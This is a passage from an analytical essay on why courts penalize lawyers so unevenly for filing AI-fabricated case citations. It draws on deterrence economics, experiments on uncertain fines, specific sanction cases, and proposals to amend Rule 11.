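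The states' disciplinary rates are better evidence of a doctor's chance of being disciplined than of whether two doctors who did the same thing received the same penalty. Oshel and Steinbrook attribute the whole 11-fold gap between states to the boards, because they see no reason to think that doctors behave worse in one state than in another. An 11-fold difference in conduct is hard to believe, but doctors aren't assigned to states at random, so conduct may explain part of the gap. The rates also depend on how easily patients can complain and how many complaints a board has the resources to investigate. Byhoff says that a violation can lead to a fine in one state and the loss of a licence in another, but the rates don't show how often that happens.

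Assuming that conduct is the same everywhere also rules out any deterrent effect. If strict boards make doctors more careful, Ohio's doctors behave better than Indiana's, and the gap in strictness between the two boards is even larger than the gap in their rates.

### Features that could justify a different penalty

**Number of fabrications.** More fake citations usually waste more of other people's time, but their number is a poor guide to carelessness. A chatbot can produce ten fake cases in one answer, and a lawyer who checks none of them may have made only one decision not to check. The number of filings is a better guide because a lawyer has to sign each one. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge removed a California lawyer from a Massachusetts insurance case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 in costs after finding fictitious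 material in three filings.

A fabricated citation can harm the other side, the court and the client. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) describes a family in Alabama whose lawyer cited nonexistent cases in a trust dispute. The Alabama Supreme Court dismissed their appeal but let the lawyer keep filing there as long as another lawyer signs off on the work. The family lost its appeal as a direct result of the judges' response to the fake citations, so judges who treat a client's loss as a reason for a heavier penalty may be counting harm they caused themselves.

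Harm also depends on luck. A fake citation that an opponent spots within a week does less damage than one that goes unnoticed until judgment, even when the lawyers were equally careless. A judge who wants to deter carelessness could therefore consider the harm the lawyer risked, whether or not it happened.

There is reason to penalize lawyers more heavily if they cite fake cases again after a warning, because the warning was not enough to stop them and they can no longer claim they thought the tool was reliable. It is less clear whether the publicity about *Mata* and later cases should count as a warning to every lawyer.

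Judges can hold a lawyer's long experience against them, because they should have known better, or treat it as evidence that the mistake was out of character, as Castel did with the clean records in *Mata*. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, a federal judge in Alabama imposed sanctions that went beyond a fine on three experienced lawyers over five erroneous ChatGPT citations in two motions. EDRM's *Reasonable or Overreach?* (2025) calls this an escalation and questions whether severe public sanctions are the right response. The case for leniency is clearer for people without lawyers. Macintosh Zheng argues that someone representing themselves who unknowingly relied on a flawed tool is not in the same position as an experienced lawyer.

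**Candour after discovery.** Feldman (2026), in *After the Hallucination*, reviewed 100 of the most recent cases in Charlotin's database that involved US lawyers and had reached a result. His main analysis covered only those with a meaningful link to AI, a final outcome and enough information about how the lawyer responded once the error came to light. Nearly all cases with highly material errors ended in a serious consequence. Serious consequences were also substantially more common when lawyers gave misleading explanations, blamed others, repeated the misconduct or introduced new errors after someone had alerted them, and markedly less common when lawyers promptly admitted the error.

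Feldman's finding fits what the appeals courts wrote about candour in *LNU* and *Fletcher*, but it doesn't settle how much difference candour makes. Lawyers may find it easier to admit one small error than thirty, in which case some of the lighter treatment would be due to the size of the error rather than the candour. Researchers also learn about a lawyer's behaviour mostly from the judge's order, and a judge who has decided on a heavy penalty has a reason to emphasise the lawyer's evasions.

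There are good reasons to treat candid lawyers more leniently. Lying to a court is a separate wrong, and a prompt admission saves others the work of tracking down the remaining fakes. But a large reduction in penalty also weakens the incentive to check the AI's output in the first place.

A judge might reduce a lawyer's penalty because exposure can harm the lawyer more than the fine does. Critics of the federal sentencing guidelines similarly argued that judges should be able to consider the reputation and earnings that white-collar offenders lose. Anderson and colleagues regard this as a dispute about what punishment is for, so comparing judges with one another can't resolve it.

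### Two cases with 23 fabrications each

*LeTennier*, a New York state appeal, and *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, the Oregon case with the largest sum in Charlotin's file, involved about the same number of fabrications.

The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* reports that the opening brief in *LeTennier* cited six nonexistent cases, and that the opposing lawyer detected them. The lawyer who filed the brief called them citation or formatting errors, and cited more fakes while defending himself. In his reply brief, he acknowledged a serious error but cited still more fakes. At the hearing, he told the judges that 90% of his citations were accurate. The legal website Xira reports at least 23 fabrications across five filings and a $5,000 sanction.

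Ho (2026), in *Oregon Judge Drops $110K on Two Lawyers for AI Hallucinations*, counts 15 nonexistent cases and eight invented quotations in *Couvrette*, 23 in all. Fortune reports 23 citations plus eight quotations, probably counting the quotations twice. The penalties totaled $110,204.38, about 22 times the sanction in *LeTennier*. If the two lawyers in *Couvrette* split the sum equally, each would pay about 11 times as much as the New York lawyer in *LeTennier*.

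The number of fabrications doesn't explain this gap, and the lawyers' behaviour after discovery explains little of it. Ho considers the conduct surrounding the errors the most important part of the Oregon case, but the New York lawyer also behaved badly, citing many of his fakes after he knew about the problem. The New York lawyer would seem to deserve the heavier penalty if prior warnings were the only consideration.

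Some of the gap may come from differences in harm and in the courts' powers. If much of the Oregon total was legal fees, it depended less on how seriously the judge, Mark Clarke, viewed the conduct, though he did call the case "a notorious outlier in both degree and volume". The New York judges in *LeTennier* could not use Rule 11 because they sat in a state court. The rest of the gap could be unjustified, or it could reflect facts that the published accounts leave out.

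A dispute in California comes closer to the 1974 experiment, because two courts considered the same filings. Jenner & Block's *California Courts Send Clear Message* describes a prosecutor who first blamed fabricated material on working too fast and later called it clerical error. The state's Court of Appeal twice refused to sanction her, without giving reasons. The California Supreme Court then unanimously told the Court of Appeal to make her explain why she should not be sanctioned. Her conduct can't explain why the two courts responded differently. But the Supreme Court was reviewing a decision rather than choosing a penalty, and the Court of Appeal may have had a good reason that it didn't state.

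### What published decisions leave out

Researchers cannot treat the published cases as a fair sample. Charlotin's database leaves out cases that no judge has decided. 404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It* describes the database as crowdsourced, so better-publicized cases are probably more likely to be included.

Judges who impose similar penalties can seem inconsistent if they differ in which decisions they publish. Suppose two judges each find fake citations in ten similar briefs and each fine two of the lawyers. The first judge publishes a decision every time, while the second publishes one only when imposing a fine. Anyone relying on published decisions would conclude that the first judge fines 20% of such lawyers and the second fines all of them.

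Missing cases could also make candour look less useful than it is. A lawyer who promptly admits a small error and withdraws the brief may never appear in a published decision. The candid lawyers who do appear would then tend to have made worse errors, and received heavier penalties, than candid lawyers in general.

Researchers also have too few cases to separate the effects of several features. Five features, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, so a sample of 100 cases has about three per combination, before allowing for differences between courts. Comparing judges' averages would take even more cases. *Equal Justice and Sentencing Practices Among Federal District Court Judges*, by TRAC, a research centre at Syracuse University, covers 301,326 defendants and 873 judges, or about 345 defendants per judge. Charlotin's file held only 587 US decisions about lawyers in October 2026.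 Even if courts had assigned all those cases at random, few judges would have handled enough of them for a reliable comparison.

Repeating the 1974 experiment would take far fewer real cases. A court system could send 50 judges the same 20 files about lawyers who had cited fake cases, but give half the judges, chosen at random, versions in which the lawyer admitted the error immediately. The difference between the two groups' penalties would show how much weight judges give to candour, and the range of penalties for the same file within each group would show how much depends on the judge. The experiment wouldn't measure how often judges overlook fake citations or let them pass without comment.

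## When the chance or size of a penalty is unpredictable

Uneven penalties can affect a lawyer's decision to check AI output in several ways, and an example with invented figures helps to separate them. In the example, checking a brief again takes $900 worth of the lawyer's time, and an unchecked brief has a 9% chance of ending in a penalty, which averages $5,000. The expected penalty is $450, half the cost of checking, so a lawyer who considers only these sums will skip the check. To change that, the average penalty would have to reach $10,000 or the chance of a penalty would have to reach 18%, since either would raise the expected penalty to $900.

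If a third of those lawyers pay nothing and the rest pay $7,500, instead of all paying $5,000, the average is still $5,000 and the expected penalty is still $450. A risk-neutral lawyer, who cares only about averages, therefore makes the same choice as before. A risk-averse lawyer dislikes the uncertainty and so has somewhat more reason to check.

Inconsistent penalties can also lower the average. If a third of the lawyers pay nothing and the rest still pay $5,000, the average falls to $3,333 and the expected penalty to $300. A judge who only issues a warning lowers the average unless another judge imposes a larger fine to offset this, and nothing requires judges to do that. People who say that inconsistent penalties deter too little may therefore be describing penalties that are too low on average.

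### How much risk aversion adds

Friesen (2009), in *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment*, sets out the usual way to model risk aversion, which comes from the economist Gary Becker. If y is a person's wealth, c the cost of obeying a rule, p the chance of a fine and F its size, the person breaks the rule when

p × U(y − F) + (1 − p) × U(y) > U(y − c),

where U(x) is the value that the person places on having x dollars. For a risk-neutral person U(x) is simply x, and the condition reduces to c > pF, the comparison made above. For a risk-averse person, losing a second $1,000 hurts more than losing the first. The square root is a convenient function with this property. The table shows how a lawyer with $20,000 in savings who valued money that way would see each arrangement.

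| Outcome in the 9% of cases | Expected penalty | Certain loss that would be equally bad |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone pays $5,000 | $450 | about $480 |
| One third pay nothing, two thirds pay $7,500 | $450 | about $500 |
| One third pay nothing, two thirds pay $5,000 | $300 | about $320 |

If penalties vary but their average stays the same, skipping the check becomes about $20 less attractive to this lawyer. If a third of the lawyers escape the penalty and the others pay no more, it becomes about $160 more attractive. The same variation in penalties deters a poorer lawyer more, making skipping the check about $70 less attractive to one with savings of $10,000. Even for that lawyer, skipping the check costs far less than the $900 needed to do it.

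The second arrangement in the table amounts to cutting the chance of a fine from 9% to 6% and raising the fine from $5,000 to $7,500. Whether that kind of unevenness deters more therefore depends on whether people respond more to the certainty of a penalty or to its severity. In Becker's model, risk-averse people respond more to a heavier fine than to an equivalent rise in the chance of one, and people who enjoy risk respond more to the rise in chance.

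Friesen compared the deterrent effects of the chance and size of a fine in an experiment with 139 students at the University of Queensland. In each of 30 rounds, the students either paid to comply with a regulation or risked an inspection and a fine. Friesen raised the chance of inspection and lowered the fine, or the reverse, keeping the expected fine the same. Heavier fines deterred the students more than equivalent increases in the chance of inspection. In a separate set of lottery choices, 83% of the students were risk-averse.

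Criminologists mostly find the opposite, that certainty matters more than severity. One possible reason is that the people in crime data differ from the students in experiments. Friesen describes an earlier price-fixing experiment in which students responded more to larger fines, while prisoners responded more to a higher chance of detection. Friesen thinks students may be the better guide to how people respond to regulation and to non-violent offences such as fraud. Another possible reason is that the students knew the exact chance of inspection, whereas people outside a laboratory have to guess.

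### When lawyers can see the unevenness coming

The reasoning so far applies to a lawyer who does not know which treatment to expect. But a lawyer usually knows who the judge is, and may know how that judge has dealt with fabricated citations. Differences between judges then become predictable, so some lawyers face a low expected penalty and others a high one, and each can act accordingly.

Known differences between judges can weaken or strengthen deterrence, depending on the average penalty. The examples here keep the 9% chance and the $900 cost of checking. If every judge imposes $12,000, the expected penalty is $1,080 and every lawyer checks. If a third of judges are known to impose nothing and the rest impose $18,000, the average is still $12,000, but lawyers in front of the lenient judges stop checking. With an average of $7,000, differences between judges increase checking instead.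 If every judge imposes $7,000, the expected penalty is $630 and nobody checks. If a third are known to impose nothing and the rest impose $10,500, the two thirds of lawyers in front of the stricter judges face an expected penalty of $945, so they check.

The economist Edward Lazear made a similar argument about speeding, which Calford and DeAngelo quote in the study described below. When police are few, it is better to tell drivers where they are, because nobody will speed on those roads. When police are plentiful, it is better to keep their locations secret. The argument fits courts fairly well, since lawyers have limited control over which judge hears a case. But it leaves lawyers who appear before strict judges with heavier penalties because the average penalty is too low.

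Lawyers can also predict leniency for candour, so it can reduce their incentive to check AI output by more than random leniency would. If judges fine everyone $7,500 except those who admit the error at once, a lawyer who plans to admit any error at once expects to pay nothing, however high the average fine is.

### Experiments with unpredictable fines

Baker, Harel and Kugler (2004), in *The Virtues of Uncertainty in Law*, varied how predictable a fine was while holding its expected cost fixed. They gave 44 undergraduates at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem 27 choices each. In every round a student had 40 shekels, about $8, and could either keep that amount or take 30 shekels more at the risk of "being caught and required to pay a fine". Two rounds drawn at random at the end determined each student's earnings.

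In some rounds the students knew both the chance of being caught and the fine, such as a 30% chance of losing 50 shekels. In others the fine was either 40 or 60 shekels. Sometimes a coin toss decided which, and sometimes the students weren't told the odds. The researchers varied the chance of being caught in the same way, using 20% or 40% instead of 30%. The table shows how many times, out of a possible 132, the students took the extra money.

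| | Fixed fine | Two possible fines, equal odds | Two possible fines, unknown odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known chance of being caught | 75 | 53 | 49 |
| Two possible chances, equal odds | 60 | 44 | 38 |
| Two possible chances, unknown odds | 52 | 44 | 31 |

Students took the money less than half as often when the size and chance of the fine were both unpredictable, and the odds unknown, as when they knew both. Most of the effect came simply from having two possible outcomes. Hiding the odds made only a marginally significant further difference.

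Taking the money always had the higher expected payoff, as skipping the check does in the lawyer's example. The rounds most like that example had a 10% chance of being caught and an average fine of 60 shekels, twice the gain from taking the money. In those rounds, 37 of the 44 students took the money when the fine was fixed at 60, and 26 did when it could be either 50 or 70.

That reaction is much stronger than the square-root calculation would predict, especially for sums of a few dollars. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary risk aversion can't account for all of it. An even chance of facing either a 5% or a 15% risk is the same as a 10% risk, yet students were more cautious when the researchers split the risk in two. The researchers warn against generalizing from small stakes to large ones, because people can view small and large losses differently.

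One of the three researchers had expected the opposite result. People who must choose between a sure loss and a possible larger one often prefer to gamble, which suggests that an offender would rather face an uncertain penalty than a certain one of the same average size. Baker and colleagues think their students instead weighed the bonus and the fine together, as one uncertain gain. A lawyer might instead see three hours of checking as a sure loss and a penalty as a possible larger one, so unpredictability could encourage the lawyer to skip the checking. But people also tend to be cautious about a small chance of a very large loss, which is closer to the lawyer's position.

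Even if unpredictable penalties deter better, a court can hardly impose them on purpose. Baker and colleagues describe a New York judge who tossed a coin in 1982 to choose between jail sentences of 20 and 30 days. The public was outraged, and the judge received an official censure. The researchers believe people object less to randomness in who gets caught, as with random tax audits, than to randomness in what happens afterwards. By that reasoning, a court that wanted to use unpredictability could check the citations in randomly selected briefs.

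### Vague announcements about the size of a fine

*Deterrence Effects of Enforcement Schemes* (2020) tested how people respond when they know only part of the range of possible fines. In the main experiment, 424 students at the University of California, San Diego, reported the number on a card, from one to five, and earned twice the reported number in dollars. Each student stated in advance what they would report for each possible card, so the researchers could see who lied.

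One group faced no checks. The other four faced a 20% chance of a check, and liars who were caught paid a fine. The first of these four groups knew the fine was $5. The second knew it was $3 or $7 with equal odds. The third knew only that it was at least $3, and the fourth only that it was at most $7. In fact, the third and fourth groups also faced equal odds of $3 or $7, so the average fine was $5 in all four.

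The groups with the fixed fine and the even chance of a $3 or $7 fine did not differ significantly on any card. Varying the fine around the same average therefore had no detectable effect in San Diego, though it had a large effect in Jerusalem. The two designs differ in many ways, and the San Diego experiment had only about 80 students in each group, which might be too few to reveal a small effect.

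Students lied least when they knew only the minimum fine. Compared with the fixed fine, this wording reduced lying by about 21 percentage points among students holding a two and by 31 points among those holding a three. It was the only wording that significantly reduced lying across all cards combined.

To find out why, the researchers ran a second experiment with 190 students and asked them what fine they expected. About half thought their own fine would be higher than the average. Lying was correlated with the fine students expected for themselves, not with what they thought others paid. Students who knew the minimum fine expected to pay $5.20 on average, and those who knew the maximum expected $4.60, but the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

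Lawyers learn about penalties for fabricated citations mostly from news reports and published decisions, which show both six-figure totals and cases that end in a warning. They therefore know that the minimum is no fine. In the San Diego experiment, the most effective wording stated a minimum penalty above zero and left people to imagine how much worse it could get. The results don't show that uncertainty would work as well when the minimum is zero.

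### When people do not know the odds of being caught

Lawyers know even less about their chances of being caught than about the size of the penalties. Several researchers have asked whether this ambiguity is itself a deterrent.

Barnum and Nagin (2021), in *Ambiguity and legal compliance*, surveyed 1,147 experienced American drivers. The drivers watched three videos of a car speeding on a highway under randomly varied conditions. They estimated the chance of a ticket, rated how sure they were of the estimate, and said whether they would speed. In general, drivers who were less sure were less willing to speed, but this effect was weaker when they thought a ticket was likely.

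Barnum and Nagin's explanation starts from the highest risk of a ticket that a person will accept. In the lawyer's example that limit is 18%, where the expected cost of a $5,000 penalty equals the cost of checking. A lawyer who is certain that the risk is 9% will skip the check. A lawyer whose best guess is 9%, but who thinks the risk could be as high as 30%, is more likely to check, because the real risk may be above the limit. If the best guess were 30%, doubt would make checking less likely, because the lawyer could hope that the real risk was below 18%. This explanation goes beyond the basic model, in which only the average of the lawyer's guesses would matter.

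One weakness of the survey is that drivers rated their own certainty, and people who are unsure may be more cautious drivers anyway. But Barnum and Nagin report that Loughran and colleagues (2011) found the same reversal in a study of young offenders, though the data did not let them measure ambiguity directly. Similarly, in a 1991 laboratory experiment on tax, hiding the exact odds of being caught increased compliance when they were around 10% and reduced it when they were around 90%. However, a 2016 study that Barnum and Nagin cite found no significant effect of ambiguity.

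Calford and DeAngelo (2022), in *Ambiguity and enforcement*, found a similar pattern in a game with 182 Purdue University students. One player divided monitoring between two roads, and the other chose to speed on either road or not at all. (The instructions described supervisors and workers, to avoid associations with the police.) In some rounds the driver could see how much monitoring each road had, and in others only the total. The payoffs made it sensible to stop speeding once the risk of being caught on the less monitored road reached 40%.

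In the version of the game where drivers received their average payoff for sure, the researchers' fitted model implies that at an expected risk of 30%, almost nobody held back when the monitoring was visible, but about a quarter did when it was hidden. At 50%, nearly everyone held back when it was visible, but only about two thirds did when it was hidden. Hiding the monitoring therefore deterred more drivers when enforcement was weak and fewer when it was strong. Calford and DeAngelo point out that part of this pattern is unavoidable, because when nearly everybody already obeys, hiding the odds can only reduce compliance. They could not tell whether individual drivers' attitudes to uncertainty changed or whether some drivers always liked it and others always disliked it.

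Calford and DeAngelo also mention an earlier laboratory game about speeding in which players broke the rule less often when they did not know which of two sets of penalties would apply, although the expected cost was the same.

If lawyers think the chance of a penalty is low, as it probably is, these results suggest that not knowing the odds makes them somewhat more careful. Not knowing could also make them slower to respond when enforcement improves. *Deterrence Effects* describes a tax experiment in which people reacted to changes in the chance of an audit when they knew the odds, but hardly at all when the odds were vague. If courts started checking every citation, lawyers might likewise change their behaviour little until they found out about the checks.

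### Heavy fines that judges hesitate to impose

Raising the average penalty to $10,000 to fix the lawyer's incentives may lead judges to impose penalties less often. Lawyers who expected this would be less afraid of the higher penalty.

Feess, Schildberg-Hörisch and colleagues tested this in *The Impact of Fine Size and Uncertainty on Punishment and Deterrence* (2015) with 144 participants in Bonn, mostly students. They paired each potential thief with a judge. The potential thief could take 2,400 points, worth €4.80, set aside for a children's charity, and the judge saw only whether the money was gone. In some rounds, money that the potential thief left alone had a 50% chance of disappearing by accident, so a judge who imposed a fine might be punishing an innocent person. The fine was either 1,200 or 3,600 points, and imposing it cost the judge nothing.

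When the money could not vanish by accident, 86% of the judges imposed the smaller fine and 83% imposed the larger one. When it could, 58% imposed the smaller fine and only 31% the larger, so tripling the fine raised the average fine for missing money from about 700 points to 1,100. The average would have reached 2,100 if the judges had imposed the larger fine as often as the smaller one.

In half the sessions, the potential thieves said what they would do for each possible number of judges willing to punish, so Feess and colleagues could calculate how much the judges' reluctance weakened deterrence. With the smaller fine and real doubt about guilt, 34% of the thieves took the money. With the larger fine, 12% would have taken it if the judges had remained as willing to punish. At the judges' actual rate of willingness, the figure was 27%, so their reluctance cancelled about two thirds of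 the extra deterrence from the larger fine.

In the other sessions, thieves could not adjust to the number of willing judges before deciding, and the larger fine had a greater effect, cutting the share who took the money from 78% to 44%. This is probably because thieves underestimated the judges' reluctance. Participants asked for predictions expected the number of willing judges out of 12 to fall from 6.3 to 5.0 as the fine tripled, but it fell from 7.0 to 3.7. A threat that judges rarely carry out can still deter people who do not know how rarely they do so. In AI cases, published decisions would gradually let lawyers find this out.

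Applying the Bonn rates to the lawyer's example gives a rough estimate of the average penalty. If 58% of judges imposed a fine of $8,600 and the rest imposed nothing, the average would be about $5,000. Tripling the fine to $25,800 would raise the average to about $15,000 if judges were equally willing to impose it, well above the $10,000 needed. If only 31% were willing, the average would be about $8,000, and skipping the check would still save money on average. Penalties would also be more uneven, with most lawyers paying nothing and the rest paying $25,800.

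How far this applies to fabricated citations depends on what a judge has to decide. There is seldom any doubt that the citation is fake. If the judge only has to decide whether a reasonable lawyer would have checked it, the case resembles the rounds without accidents, in which larger fines hardly changed the judges' behaviour. There is more room for doubt when the judge has to find bad faith, and a heavier fine could make a judge more reluctant to find it.

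The evidence for such reluctance is mixed. Feess and colleagues cite a similar experiment, by Baumann and Friehe, in which the size of the sanction did not affect how often people punished. But even the larger fine in Bonn was only €7.20. Legal scholars have argued since the 1930s that jurors and witnesses may refuse to cooperate when a punishment seems unfairly harsh. That could happen with a ruinous fine even when nobody doubts the facts.

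### From students who cheat to lawyers who do not check

The participants in these experiments knew when they were breaking a rule. The San Diego students knew which card they had, and the thieves in Bonn knew whether they had taken the money. A lawyer who skips a check knows only that the brief might contain a fabrication, and may think this very unlikely. If the lawyer in the example believes that the chance of a penalty is 1% instead of 9%, a fixed $5,000 penalty is as bad as a certain loss of about $54, and the uneven version is as bad as one of about $56. For someone so confident in the tool, changing how courts distribute penalties would make almost no difference.

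The experiments also left out most of what a lawyer stands to lose, because participants chose anonymously, for small sums, and with no risk to their careers. Uneven fines matter most to lawyers who have little reputation to lose or who expect nobody to hear about the case. For others, the damage from exposure can be reason enough to check AI output. Larger stakes could also make people more averse to gambles than the students were, and unpredictability would then deter lawyers more than these experiments suggest.

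A lawyer may also check out of professional duty, and a fine can weaken that motive. In San Diego, 23% of the students told the truth about every card when nobody checked and there was no fine. With a known fine of $5, only 3% did, although far fewer students lied every time. With the less predictable fines, about 10% were completely truthful. Feess and colleagues also cite two experiments in which a small penalty deterred less than none at all. A lawyer who sees a fine of a few hundred dollars as the price of saving three hours might treat checking as optional. That risk comes from a small, predictable fine, and a public reprimand would be much harder to see as a price.

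Lawyers also learn from experience, which these experiments mostly did not allow. In Jerusalem the students found out only at the end whether they had been caught, whereas a lawyer files one brief after another, usually without a penalty. With a 9% chance of a penalty each time, a lawyer who skips the check on ten briefs has a 39% chance of getting through all ten without one. If judges let off a third of the lawyers they would have penalized, that rises to 54%, even if the others pay enough to keep the average penalty the same. More lawyers would then get through a run of unchecked briefs without a penalty to teach them that the risk is real, although a judge's warning might teach some of them.

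## When the rule itself is unclear or applied unequally

Lawyers can be unsure what the rule requires, as well as how likely or large a penalty is. Every lawyer knows not to cite a nonexistent case, but may not know how much checking a judge will expect, such as whether they must open cases that a legal database has linked or check a trusted colleague's citations. The basic model of deterrence treats this doubt as one more probability. If there is a 50% chance that the judge will find no breach, the expected penalty halves, just as it would if there were a 50% chance that nobody noticed the fake citation.

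The legal scholars Feldman and Teichman (2009), in *Are All Legal Probabilities Created Equal?*, tested whether people respond differently to uncertainty from an imprecise law than to uncertainty from imperfect enforcement of a clear one. They gave several hundred students in Israel and the United States different versions of a hypothetical scenario, all with the same expected penalty. Students were less likely to comply when the law was imprecise.

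An unclear rule may let people pick the reading that suits them and feel that they are complying, whereas someone who breaks a clear rule knows it. *The letter versus the spirit of the law*, a study of how ordinary people judge culpability, describes this self-serving reasoning. It cites research in which people set their own standard of what was reasonable under a contract, depending on how uncertain the situation was.

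Feldman and Teichman's students answered questions about an imagined situation, and lawyers might be more careful with a licence at stake. But Rule 11 leaves room for the same excuse, because it requires only an inquiry "reasonable under the circumstances". In *Flowz Digital v. Dalal*, which Rodriguez describes, a lawyer argued that he had acted in good faith because he had used Lexis+ AI, a well-known legal research product. The judge said that good-faith use of a reputable tool was no excuse, and imposed a monetary sanction. Lawyers who hear of that ruling can no longer assume that using a respected tool excuses them from checking its output.

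### Which kinds of uncertainty matter

In *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, Baker and Raskolnikov modelled a risk-neutral business deciding how much effort to put into obeying a rule. Uncertainty about detection or the size of the penalty makes no difference to this business as long as the average stays the same, as in the earlier calculations. Uncertainty about what the law requires or about the facts makes it worse off if either the penalty or the chance of one grows with the seriousness of the breach.

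The harm happens because a business pays a larger penalty if the regulator turns out to require more than the business expected, but gets nothing back for its extra effort if the regulator requires less.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that an hour of checking costs a lawyer $300, and that a judge always discovers and penalizes a lawyer who has checked for less time than the judge thinks reasonable. The lawyer may know that the judge requires three hours, or may know only that the judge is equally likely to require two or four.

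| Penalty | Judge requires three hours | Judge requires two or four hours |
|---|---|---|
| $500 for each missing hour | Checks for three hours; total cost $900 | Checks for two hours; expected cost $1,100 |
| $1,000 for any shortfall | Checks for three hours; total cost $900 | Does not check; total cost $1,000 |
| $1,500 for any shortfall | Checks for three hours; total cost $900 | Checks for four hours; total cost $1,200 |

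The unclear rule costs the lawyer more in every row, but it leads to less checking in the first two rows and more in the third. A fixed penalty doesn't always make an unclear rule more expensive for the lawyer. If the judge were equally likely to require one hour or five, and the penalty were $1,000, the lawyer would check for one hour at an expected total cost of $800, which is less than under the clear rule.

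Baker and Raskolnikov studied what uncertainty costs the business rather than how carefully it behaves, but they summarize earlier work on deterrence. Craswell and Calfee (1986) found that uncertainty can make people either too careful or not careful enough when any breach brings the full penalty. Craswell and Calfee, and Kahan (1989), found that uncertainty leaves people under-deterred when the penalty rises gradually. The first row of the table fits that finding, but only because the penalty is low. If the penalty were more than $600 for each missing hour, the lawyer would check for four hours.

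Penalties that rise with the seriousness of the breach seem to suit AI cases, since a lawyer who checked most of the citations was less careless than one who checked none. Judges also probably pursue the worst cases first, which has the same effect in the model. Baker and Raskolnikov advise reformers to clarify what the law requires before trying to make penalties more predictable. So if lawyers are close to risk-neutral, the disagreement about what counts as a breach matters more than the wide range of fines.

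Baker and Raskolnikov cite a survey of 2,580 businesses in 35 jurisdictions as evidence that businesses dislike legal uncertainty. Three quarters of those surveyed said they would accept higher taxes in return for clearer guidance on tax planning, though they may simply have been averse to risk.

Uncertainty about the law can also help a business that needs a cautious regulator's approval in advance. The regulator will refuse whether its requirements turn out high or very high, so the business loses little from extra uncertainty, but it gains if they turn out very low. This has little bearing on lawyers, who don't need approval before they file a brief.

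An unclear rule can also lead a judge to punish a careful lawyer. If an unchecked brief had a 9% chance of leading to a $5,000 penalty and checking removed that risk, checking would save the lawyer $450 on average. If a careful lawyer still faced a 3% chance of the penalty, checking would save only $300. Letting off a third of the careless lawyers who would otherwise be penalized would have the same effect in the basic model, because it would cut their risk from 9% to 6%. But in two experiments where participants could steal from one another, Rizzolli and Stanca (2012) found that punishing the innocent weakened deterrence more than letting off the guilty.

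### Carelessness and bad faith

The main legal uncertainty in US federal courts concerns cases where a judge acts without a motion from the other side, as judges generally do with fabricated citations. Rodriguez traces the disagreement to 1993, when the current procedures took effect. The 21-day period for withdrawing a filing does not apply when the judge raises the matter. The drafting committee wrote in its notes that judges would ordinarily use this power only in situations "akin to a contempt of court".

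Appeals courts have read that remark in three ways. The First, Third, Fifth, Sixth and Tenth Circuits ask whether a reasonable lawyer would have done the same. A federal court applying Third Circuit law in *Gardner v. Combs* (2025) quoted that circuit's view that Rule 11 "requires only negligence, not bad faith". The Fourth, Ninth and Eleventh Circuits require conduct akin to contempt. The Second Circuit has the strictest test and requires actual bad faith.

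The Second Circuit adopted its bad faith test in 2003, in a trademark case where a judge had sanctioned lawyers for letting a client submit a false statement. Its main reason was that the lawyers had no opportunity to withdraw the filing. Judge Underhill dissented because he thought the committee had only been predicting how often judges would use the power to sanction. He also pointed out that the rule's drafters had abandoned the bad faith test in 1983.

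Furman (2024), in *United States of America v. Michael Cohen*, gives the fullest explanation of how that test protects a careless lawyer. Cohen, who had served a prison sentence for tax and other crimes, wanted the court to end his supervision early. He got three cases from Google Bard, an AI chatbot that he took for a "super-charged search engine", and emailed them to his lawyer, David Schwartz (not the Steven Schwartz of *Mata*). Schwartz did not look them up because he assumed that they came from Danya Perry, a respected trial lawyer who had commented on an earlier draft. The government's lawyers did not notice that the cases were fake, but Perry did and told the court.

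Judge Furman called the citations "embarrassing and certainly negligent, perhaps even grossly negligent". But he believed Schwartz's account of the mistake, and all three powers he considered using required bad faith. Rule 11 covers civil cases, so he applied it to this criminal case by analogy. He concluded that he could not sanction Schwartz, whose conduct showed "extreme carelessness" at most.

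In *Mata*, Judge Castel based his finding of bad faith partly on "conscious avoidance" of the truth. A New York lawyer who suspects that a case is fake and chooses not to check therefore risks a penalty, while one who never considers the possibility may not. This gives lawyers little reason to consider whether the cases they cite are real.

The 21-day rule adds to the problem. If an opponent seeks sanctions against a careless but honest New York lawyer, the lawyer can withdraw the brief within 21 days. If the judge acts without a motion, the lawyer can show a lack of bad faith. Either way, the lawyer can avoid a Rule 11 penalty, although a licensing body could still act and publicity could still harm the lawyer.

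Judges did nothing in five of the cases on Rodriguez's list. Two of those came from New York, and in a third, a Virginia judge found *Cohen* instructive. But judges imposed Rule 11 sanctions in at least four other New York cases on the list, so the bad faith test does not always protect lawyers in New York from sanctions.

Judges can also disagree about what bad faith means. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, the Alabama case, one of three lawyers added ChatGPT's citations to two motions. The other two did not know and trusted an experienced partner's work, much as Schwartz trusted Perry's. The judge, acting under the court's inherent power, found all three lawyers' conduct "tantamount to bad faith". She reprimanded them publicly, removed them from the case, referred them to the state bar and made them give her order to every client, opposing lawyer and judge in their current cases. The two lawyers who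 hadn't used ChatGPT had a duty to review the motions, but Schwartz also had a duty to check the citations he filed.

### Proposals for a clearer rule

Rodriguez would amend Rule 11 to apply the same objective test whether a judge or an opponent raises the matter. He also wants the drafting committee to say what a reasonable inquiry into AI output involves. Lawyers would have to take reasonable steps to confirm that each authority exists and supports the point, and to review any AI-written argument for logic, clarity and merit. They could not delegate this duty to a colleague or a machine.

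His objective test would remove the defence that succeeded in *Cohen*, but "reasonable steps" leaves open how much checking is enough, and two judges could easily disagree about how clear an argument is. An explicit duty to open and read every cited case would be more precise.

Rodriguez would also end the 21-day protection for filings that cite nonexistent authorities. An opponent could file a motion at once, with a sworn account of the search for the cases, and the judge could treat withdrawal as a reason for a lighter penalty. This would make a penalty more likely once an opponent has spotted a fake. But lawyers who could no longer avoid a penalty by withdrawing a brief would have less reason to withdraw it quickly, so judges would have to reduce the penalty enough to encourage withdrawal. His last proposal, to let judges award legal fees without a motion, concerns the size of penalties.

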